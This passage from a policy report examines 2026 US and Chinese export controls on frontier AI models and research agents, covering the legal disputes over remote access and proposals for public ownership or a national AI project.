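Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Export law no longer required Anthropic to coordinate with officials over which American and foreign organizations could have Mythos 5, but it continued to do so, which left the government with some influence over the choice.

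### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a provision of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will end up using them.

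Neither ground depended on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for closed model weights. But to cover Anthropic's customers, Commerce had to treat the models as items under the EAR, treat access to them as an export, and justify a license requirement for every foreigner. Lawyers have raised serious objections to all three steps.

BIS had previously regulated weights and source code, but Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time it had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required for the development, production or use of something else, such as the manufacturing instructions for a controlled chip. Lutnick did not identify what Fable 5 was required to develop, produce or use. The definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was almost certainly not written with systems like Fable 5 in mind.

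The worldwide scope is also difficult to justify under section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. A model that finds software flaws could obviously help a Chinese intelligence service, but it is much less obvious why that should require a license for a nurse in Manchester who uses it to write emails. Commerce could answer that Anthropic did not know whether an account belonged to the nurse or to an intelligence officer posing as one. That is a reasonable argument for a short emergency restriction, but in the longer run it supports checking customers' identities more than banning them all.

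The biggest dispute is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all, since the customer receives only the model's answers. BIS had long held that remote use of software is normally not an export, and said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, the industry widely relied on these opinions, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

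For a foreigner inside the United States, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and neither does potential access that reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable 5 user learns even less about how the model works than a person in those examples would learn about the item, and calls treating an answer as a release of the model "a considerable stretch."

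The order had its strongest legal basis against the foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, because showing someone the weights probably does release technology. Commerce was probably least worried about these engineers. The legal basis was much weaker against the public, including the unknown users who seem to have prompted the order.

### The arguments from distillation and outputs

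Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to access to its technology, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to build a similar model. Export controls on weights are meant to prevent roughly the same outcome.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a person can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backward from the object code to the source, but the EAR still do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd, then, if the mere possibility of distillation made access to a model a release.

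The analogy isn't perfect, because distillation has become a practical way to improve a competing model. But in one way distillation is further from a release than reverse engineering, which recovers something close to the original program. Distillation produces different weights with some of the same abilities, and the customer never learns the developer's methods.

Distillation is also a poor justification for requiring a license for every foreign user. A laboratory distilling a model needs far more answers than one person asks for. A rule aimed at distillation could limit how many answers each customer receives, or require developers to monitor for suspicious patterns, as Anthropic already does with its classifiers.

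Rozenshtein offers Commerce a more promising theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. If a foreign user asks for help with a cyberattack and the model writes working attack code, that answer may be information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and the developer has plainly given it to the user. This theory avoids the question of whether the user has received any part of the model.

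However, the theory covers only dangerous answers. A recipe or a contract summary is not controlled technology, so Commerce would still have to explain why it restricted every answer. It could argue that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, but that argument depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name, not particular outputs. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet offer only potential access, which BIS says is not a release.

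The output theory would let the government restrict research agents' help with some hardware and weapons, but it would not cover most automated AI research. An agent that designed a controlled chip for a foreign customer might be exporting technology on the developer's behalf. Improving the customer's training script probably would not count as an export of controlled technology, because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights and most software for training ordinary models needs no license.

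The government might have tried other laws, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury administers sanctions under that act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials," which raises a free-speech objection, and sanctions normally target particular countries or people. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish an entry in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, specifying which technical features trigger a license requirement. Developers could then check their models against the entry before release, but the entry would not by itself settle whether remote use is an export.

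### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has been considering, would settle much of this argument by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled US item over a network from a different location, if this poses a serious risk to national security.

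If the bill became law, the government would no longer have to argue that a user in Toronto had received the technology stored on a server in Virginia. It would be enough that the user had reached a controlled item over the internet. The bill's definition also seems to cover a foreigner in New York using the same server. It would fit a Chinese laboratory that rents a research agent much better than the present definition of an export does.

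Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item and that foreign access posed a serious risk. The control list has no entry for model weights, so Commerce would need to create one or send another letter. The bill would therefore strengthen the legal basis for an order like the one in June, but would not require the government to publish the standards behind it.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The page lists referral to the Senate Banking Committee as the latest step and Senate passage as pending. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. The 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office.

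Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce did not already have this power. Mayer Brown calls it a legislative judgment that BIS needs additional authority. This reading is fair but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. BIS later avoided the question in its November rule by controlling chips instead.

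### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A court nearly had to decide the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

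Legion was well placed to challenge the order because it was an American customer with a contract, and the order had cut it off from a product it used every day. Even if Anthropic could have restored service to Americans, Legion's staff in Canada would have needed a license. But Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, and no judge ruled on whether remote access is an export.

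That outcome favors the government. If Commerce lifts each order within a few weeks, customers have little reason to keep suing, and developers may prefer to negotiate with the officials who control their exports. Anthropic disagreed publicly with the June order but complied and worked with the government to get it lifted. The next company to receive such a letter will have no more legal certainty than Anthropic had.

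### Controlling a research agent sold as a service

A government can cut off foreign access to a hosted model very quickly. The June order took effect on a Friday evening, and Anthropic had turned both models off within hours. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies months to prepare, and data centers have 90 days to comply with part of the November 2026 rule. A government that might want to stop foreign sales at short notice therefore has good reason to prefer hosted research agents to exported weights.

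BIS did not have to consult other departments before issuing the order, and Kessler told the House committee in July that it had gone through no interagency review. He said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for license applications. BIS can therefore impose a license requirement with less scrutiny than it would need to grant a license under that requirement.

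His answer leaves open whether Commerce complied with section 4817's own process for identifying emerging technologies, which involves interagency review and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about this in a June 18 letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick cited section 4817 as well as the rule on is-informed letters, so the usual practice for such letters may not excuse him from that process.

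The members also asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against it, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. Without these answers, a developer planning a release can't tell whether it can sell its next research agent in Germany without an order arriving three days after launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but another company couldn't test its model against that standard.

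The effect of such an order depends heavily on what the developer knows about its customers. Anthropic already refused Chinese-owned companies, but a company's ownership does not show the citizenship of each employee who uses the models. A developer that sold research agents only to a few hundred laboratories could collect users' citizenship in advance and cut off only foreign users, while one that sells to the public has to verify millions of people or disconnect everyone.

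Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that controls on access shift the responsibility for vetting users and judging their intentions from governments to companies. Companies may be better at this than BIS, since they can see the traffic. But they lose revenue whenever they refuse a customer, and they can hardly be expected to guess at a threat the government won't describe.

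The order treated Anthropic's foreign researchers especially clumsily. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the people needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic's foreign staff lost permission to use the company's two best models for two weeks, and they were not allowed to use Fable 5 again until June 30. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent employees for good reason. If controls on research agents are meant to preserve an American lead, keeping those agents from researchers at American companies works against that goal.

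The loss to customers was probably small this time. In METR's pilot, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using the older Opus 4.6. At that rate, a laboratory that had to fall back on Opus 4.6 for 18 days would have done the work of 10 days with Fable 5 (18 / 1.8), a loss of roughly eight days. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, because the newer Opus 4.8 was still available, most research is less suited to AI than the pilot's task, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few laboratories could have come to depend on it.

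They could also switch to another company, since the letter applied only to Anthropic. On June 13, a foreign laboratory could still rent a capable research agent from OpenAI. To keep such agents from foreigners for long, Commerce would have to send letters to every leading American developer and repeat them for new models, or publish a general rule. Either step would lead more allies to look for alternatives.

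### Voluntary agreements after June

Officially, the government went back to the voluntary system that Trump had ordered on June 2. A developer may still release a model without showing it to the government first, but since the June letter, it risks a license requirement if it does. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

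Agencies finished the framework at the start of August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and proposed changes, according to Fortune (2026). Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach" and cited the June 12 order. At a White House meeting that week, the leading companies agreed to the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it, so smaller developers could not see which models it covered or what its thresholds were. Secrecy may be sensible for tests of hacking abilities, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but it is harder to justify for the rules that determine which companies have to take the tests.

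On September 29, Trump announced a broader accord with the industry. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee examine the auditor's reports. They also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

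Trump called the accord "morally binding." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and enforcement were unclear. A bill that would have required model reviews failed to advance the same day, so neither the accord nor the August framework is backed by a statute.

In early December, a White House task force met the companies, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that it set a deadline for hiring the accord's auditor. The companies also committed to minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an account of the White House's announcement in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An outside audit might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic could not agree on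 how bad the jailbreak was, but it would not have helped Anthropic identify which of its users were foreign.

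## China's controls on frontier models

China proposed export controls on its most capable AI models on October 16, 2026, about a month before the United States formally took closed model weights off its own control list. The proposal is part of Announcement No. 48, which the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), issued with the science ministry. The announcement would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

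### A draft list and a duty to register

The additions to the list are only a draft, and the ministries took public comments on them until November 15. But the announcement also required registration of exports of the same 40 technologies, starting immediately and lasting until the revised list comes into force. The headline of *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) is therefore accurate only about the registration requirement.

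Companies have to register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. This includes unfinished deals. For example, a company in Hangzhou that agreed in September to license a listed model to a Thai bank, but had not yet delivered it, would have had to register. To register, the exporter fills in an online form before the export, giving its name, the recipient, the destination, a description of the technology and its purpose, and an estimated price. The announcement does not require the exporter to wait for approval.

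The ministry can also order a company to register in other cases by sending it a notice. This resembles BIS's is-informed letters, although registering is much less burdensome than getting a license. Otherwise, exporters decide for themselves whether they must register, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's transcript of a ministry spokesperson's answers.

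If the ministries adopt the draft, it will ban exports of 14 of the technologies, including AI systems that write and mutate malicious code. Companies will need a license to export the other 26, which include AI tools that help people find software vulnerabilities.

### TikTok, Manus and changes of ownership

China had used the list to control AI software before. In August 2020, the two ministries added 23 technologies from several fields to the restricted group, including speech recognition and personalized content recommendation. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. ByteDance now needed a Chinese license to hand over the app's recommendation algorithm, so Beijing could block the most valuable part of the sale.

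The case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, probably explains why the 2026 registration duty covers changes of ownership. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build Manus's agent into its own products.

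Chinese ministries began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

The government stopped the deal even though Manus had left China months before the sale. But it used investment law, and acted only after the companies had announced the purchase. Even if an order of that kind returns the shares, engineers still know what they have learned about each other's systems. Registration gives officials earlier warning, because the company has to report the change of control beforehand.

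荣 treats the new list and a State Council regulation on outbound investment as two halves of one system. The regulation, in force since July 1, governs where Chinese AI companies move their people and shares. The list determines which technologies count as core national assets, so a founder can check it before negotiating with a foreign buyer.

### Which models the draft covers

A model's core technology would need an export license if the model meets any one of three tests, which 荣 sets out:

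- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The operations test uses the same threshold as the American AI Diffusion Rule, and better training methods weaken it in the same way. The other two tests cover some models that it misses. For example, the model described earlier has 2 trillion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. The Chinese draft would cover it because of its size, whereas the American rule would not have.

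A parameter threshold is easy to check, since anyone with the model file can count the parameters. It is also easy to avoid, because a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below the threshold with 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 ranks it in the global top ten.

The ranking test comes closest to measuring what a model can do. It adjusts automatically as the field advances, because a model ranked fifth in the spring may be fifteenth by winter. The spokesperson promised to take outdated technologies off the list, and this test would drop outdated models without a new announcement. The number of Chinese models it covers also depends on foreign competitors. If American companies held eight of the ten places, only two Chinese models could meet the test.

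Whether a model needs a license can depend on who does the ranking. Public leaderboards disagree, and the gap between tenth and eleventh place is often smaller than the margin of error. A company could also begin talks with a customer when its model is twelfth, only for an update to lift it to ninth before delivery. A developer could try to avoid the license requirement by withholding its best results, though it would lose publicity.

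The AI Diffusion Rule had a provision against distillation, but none of the three Chinese tests deals with distillation directly. If the Chinese annex has no similar provision, a developer could export a small distilled model freely as long as the model stayed out of the top ten.

The draft also controls some models because of their training data, regardless of size. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data" and the strictest protection to "core data," which bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. Companies could not export a model trained on core data and would need a license to export one trained on important data. If regulators classed a collection of hospital records as important, for example, even a small diagnostic model trained on it would need a license. Someone who holds a model's weights can sometimes extract some of its training data, so exporting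 even a model with limited abilities could expose protected data.

### Agents, chips and know-how

The United States has never had a control-list entry for AI agents. China's draft has one, with its own performance tests. 荣 reports that an agent technology would be restricted if it reached any of these levels:

| Ability | Level at which a license is required |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the steps |
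| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, takes at most twice as long as a single agent, and reaches 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

These levels are not as high as they look. If an agent completes each step with a probability of 90%, and its failures are independent and it never corrects them, the chance that it completes all 20 steps is

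0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An agent that fails seven jobs out of eight could therefore need a license. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so one at this level would probably succeed more than 12% of the time. The planning test still seems likely to cover many commercial agents, not just the best. It is also hard to apply, because the result depends on which tasks the tester chooses and what counts as a step.

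Export of an agent technology that reaches the required level is banned, rather than restricted, if the technology is mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. For example, a company could apply for a license to export software that coordinates 60 agents in a warehouse, but it could not export a version designed for the army.

Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's explanation mentions automated AI research. The ministry says it is worried about attacks on sensitive computer systems and the loss of human control over AI. But a research agent has to plan long tasks and use many tools, and it often works with other agents, so a good one would probably meet at least one of the tests. The draft would then restrict its export because of these abilities, whatever the agent was built to do.

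The controls also cover the equipment behind the models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists methods for designing AI chips whose parts are stacked or packed closely together. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from a state-media account, also lists the high-speed links that connect chips in large computing clusters. China still trails in making advanced chips, but these designs help it get more out of the chips it has.

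The rules are less clear on training know-how. Chinese law on technology exports covers transfers of trade secrets and technical services as well as patents, so a company that taught a foreign partner how it trained a listed model would probably be exporting technology. The same goes for source code and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign engineer who works on a model in Beijing therefore does not seem to trigger the rule, whereas the same work in San Francisco could be a deemed export under American law.

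### Open weights and customers abroad

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 is therefore exempt because Moonshot AI has already published its weights, even though its 2.8 trillion parameters are well above the threshold. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) described it in July as the largest open-source model in the world. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but this exemption does not apply to it because Baidu has kept the model closed.

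Releasing the weights of an unpublished model would count as an export, but the company would get an automatic license. The spokesperson said that such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reported them. 玉渊谭天 reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered under the temporary duty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

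China's open releases could continue under the draft, but officials would learn of each one beforehand. BIS never asked American developers for such notice. The Chinese government would also have a procedure it could tighten later, for instance by licensing very capable models only after a security test. At present it has commercial and diplomatic reasons not to, since free models help Chinese companies gain users abroad. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes.

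The rules for closed models depend on where the weights are and who controls them. If a Brazilian bank uses ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, Baidu needs no license. 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the commerce ministry excludes from the controls remote access through programming interfaces, apps, websites and online software, as well as small versions that run on a user's own device. If Baidu installs the model in its own data center in São Paulo, it needs a license but may get one automatically. If it installs the model on the bank's computers, it has to apply for an ordinary license and could be refused.

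China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. In AI, they would most affect companies that want a private copy of a closed Chinese model, though many of these could download an open one instead. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts clearer limits for Chinese AI companies that expand overseas. According to 玉渊谭天, the ministries adjusted the AI entries after consulting the industry for months, but companies still want clearer instructions on how to comply.

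### Chinese and American designs compared

| | US AI Diffusion Rule | US rules since November 19, 2026 | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Closed model weights and advanced chips | Advanced chips, including many that Chinese companies rent abroad | Core technology of models and agents, AI chip design, links between chips |
| Threshold for models | 10^26 training operations, or more if open models caught up | None | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank; any size if trained on protected data |
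| Open weights | Exempt | No control | Exempt once public; automatic license for new releases |
| Remote access to models | No control | No general rule | Exempt |
| Legal force | On the books from January 2025 to November 2026, but never enforced | In force | Draft, with a registration duty in force since October 16 |

The American AI Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft both restrict private copies of closed weights but let developers publish weights or sell access over the internet. A laboratory in Toronto could therefore rent a Chinese research agent without a Chinese export license, even if the agent and its underlying model were both on the list. Only the United States has used export law to cut off remote access to a model, which it did in June 2026.

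玉渊谭天 argues that the United States sorts buyers by country, while China regulates the act of exporting a technology and sets objective, measurable standards. The thresholds are the same for every destination, and the spokesperson said the list was not aimed at any country. But exporters have to report the destination and recipient, officials can weigh both when deciding on a license, and members of China's AI organization get easier terms. The Manus case also suggests that an American buyer would have more difficulty than most.

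The stated purpose fits some of the tests better than others. Controls on malicious code serve to prevent misuse. A high parameter count or a top-ten rank makes the technology behind a model valuable, but it does not make the model dangerous. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a way to limit transfers of tools Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. That aim better explains the model tests, and also why the registration duty covers the sale of a company. When Meta tried to buy Manus, it stood to gain not just the agent but also the engineers and their methods, which a foreign customer does not get by paying for answers over the internet.

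## Proposals for a nationalized or single national AI project

American and Chinese export controls leave models with the companies that built them. Some American politicians and writers want the US government to own part of the American companies, direct their work, merge them into one project or seize them. A government with that much control could keep research agents in the country without a license system by declining to sell them abroad.

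Some supporters are concerned about national security and argue that AI will decide the military balance, so the state must guard it and stay ahead of China. Others object to corporate power. They argue that because a few executives control a technology that could take other people's jobs, the public should have votes and a share of the profits.

The security case and the case against corporate power conflict over pace. People who make the security case want to win a race, while Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of corporate power in AI, wants Americans to be able to slow the technology down. The two cases also suggest different export policies. If a laboratory in Toronto rents an American AI research agent, a security official may consider this a leak, but a public fund that owns half the developer would earn money from the rental.

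Some industry leaders take the prospect of nationalization seriously. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been warning other executives about nationalization for six months.

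### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies and put the stock in a publicly owned fund. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a seven-member commission that would control the public's shares in AI companies. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public got half of the AI business.

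Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million ≈ $1,030 each

Most of the fund's value would have to come from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $380 billion in February. Half of their combined value is $616 billion, or 9% of the fund. The estimate depends heavily on what the AI businesses of the largest technology companies would be worth after a breakup. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses if values fell. The public would have paid nothing for the stock, but the payments it receives would shrink.

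The developers would still hold the weights, rent out research agents and sell abroad under the current export rules. The commission could try to stop a sale, but half the stock does not always carry half the votes. If a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founders' shares with ten votes each, 50 ordinary shares would give the public half the company but only 50 of the 280 votes, or 18%. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed published before the bill, also proposed giving the government as many board seats as the other owners, which would help with this problem.

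Public ownership could make controls on research agents less likely. Foreign sales would add to the fund's income, so a commission that stopped those sales would cut payments to American voters.

President Trump is interested in a smaller version. Nolan (2026) reports that on June 5 he suggested companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes him saying that he and Sanders "have certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

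A 5% stake would normally give the government little say unless it came with special rights, often called a golden share. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If OpenAI's 5% came with a veto over foreign sales, it would give the government more control over research agents than Sanders's 50% might.

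### Contracts and emergency powers

A government can also direct a company's work without owning any of it. In a November 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every mental domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

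The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposes a national AI project that is closer to ordinary defense procurement than to a secret government laboratory. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give items the project needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders.

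A supplier must fill a DX order before any lower-rated or commercial one. Suppose a chip maker has promised 100,000 chips to a cloud company, and the project then orders 60,000 of them under a DX rating. The project gets its 60,000 first, and the cloud company waits for the rest of its order. The government pays for the chips and does not take over the factory.

The recommendation does not specify the program's budget, who would run it or who would own the finished system. Under contracts of this kind, the companies would presumably keep their weights and sell whatever capacity the government left them. Foreign customers could lose access to research agents just because the project had taken the chips. Congress has not created the program. In 2025, the commission instead emphasized a large quantum technology initiative (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative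 to beat China*, 2025).

The priority system rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president put government orders first and direct scarce goods toward national defense. Some people on the left hope to use the act against the AI companies, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman explained in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars in November 2025.

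Ackerman expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a bailout on national security grounds. The government could then use the act to set prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory," or put the companies into receivership.

Ackerman conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalization. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during a labor dispute, and a year later Congress let the part of the act on requisitioning property lapse. Ackerman suggested that Congress restore that part.

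### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested these powers in February 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions.

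On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree to the Pentagon's terms, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if he didn't. Rozenshtein (2026) concludes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of using the act depends on what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. An order for the model Anthropic already sells, without the restrictions, looks fairly similar to a normal priority order. An order to train a new version without safeguards would require Anthropic to make something it does not sell, which is harder to justify under a law about priorities.

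Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to mobilize industry in emergencies. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the act. Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Duffy calls this "a legally dubious power play" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

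Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

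The dispute suggests that the US government can punish an AI developer more easily than it can command one. The Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms it wanted, and Anthropic kept its weights and its restrictions. The $200 million contract gave the government little leverage because it equaled only about 0.05% of Anthropic's value, which Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put at $380 billion. The designation was a bigger threat because it could also affect Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

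The appeals court's reasoning could matter more than the outcome. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but every developer of a closed-weight model has that ability. If the Pentagon took the argument seriously, it would want its own copies of the weights and people who can retrain them, which would bring it much closer to running an AI laboratory.

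### A merged project under government direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known description of a national AI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. His main claim, which he called "not normative, but descriptive," was that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that it would not let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

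Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI laboratories might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalization. In his scenario, cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, and the laboratories would agree "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would need extreme vetting and have less freedom to leave.

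He gave several reasons why only the government could do this:

- A private company probably cannot protect its weights and methods from the full force of Chinese espionage.
- An executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so the technology needs the same chain of command as nuclear weapons.
- Competing companies may skimp on safety, while a single project with a clear lead could pause for a few months to fix a problem.
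- Only the government can defend the country against new weapons and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

*Situational Awareness* has influenced other plans. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. But the government could help guard several companies without merging them, so security alone does not justify a single project.

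At first, the merged project would use its research agents mainly for improving AI and for defense. Aschenbrenner imagined a hundred million AI systems doing a decade's research in a year. Military uses would stay with the government, but companies could sell civilian products once the danger had passed. He compared this to Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He also expected developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best ones.

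Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the project, as Britain joined the United States in developing the atomic bomb. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. For example, a Brazilian hospital might get an AI doctor, but a Brazilian laboratory could not rent AI agents to build a rival model.

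As of December 2026, the leading laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for them. Aschenbrenner was right that officials would become alarmed about hacking and intervene suddenly, but they used export law, voluntary agreements and the threat of emergency powers, and left the companies private.

### Outright ownership

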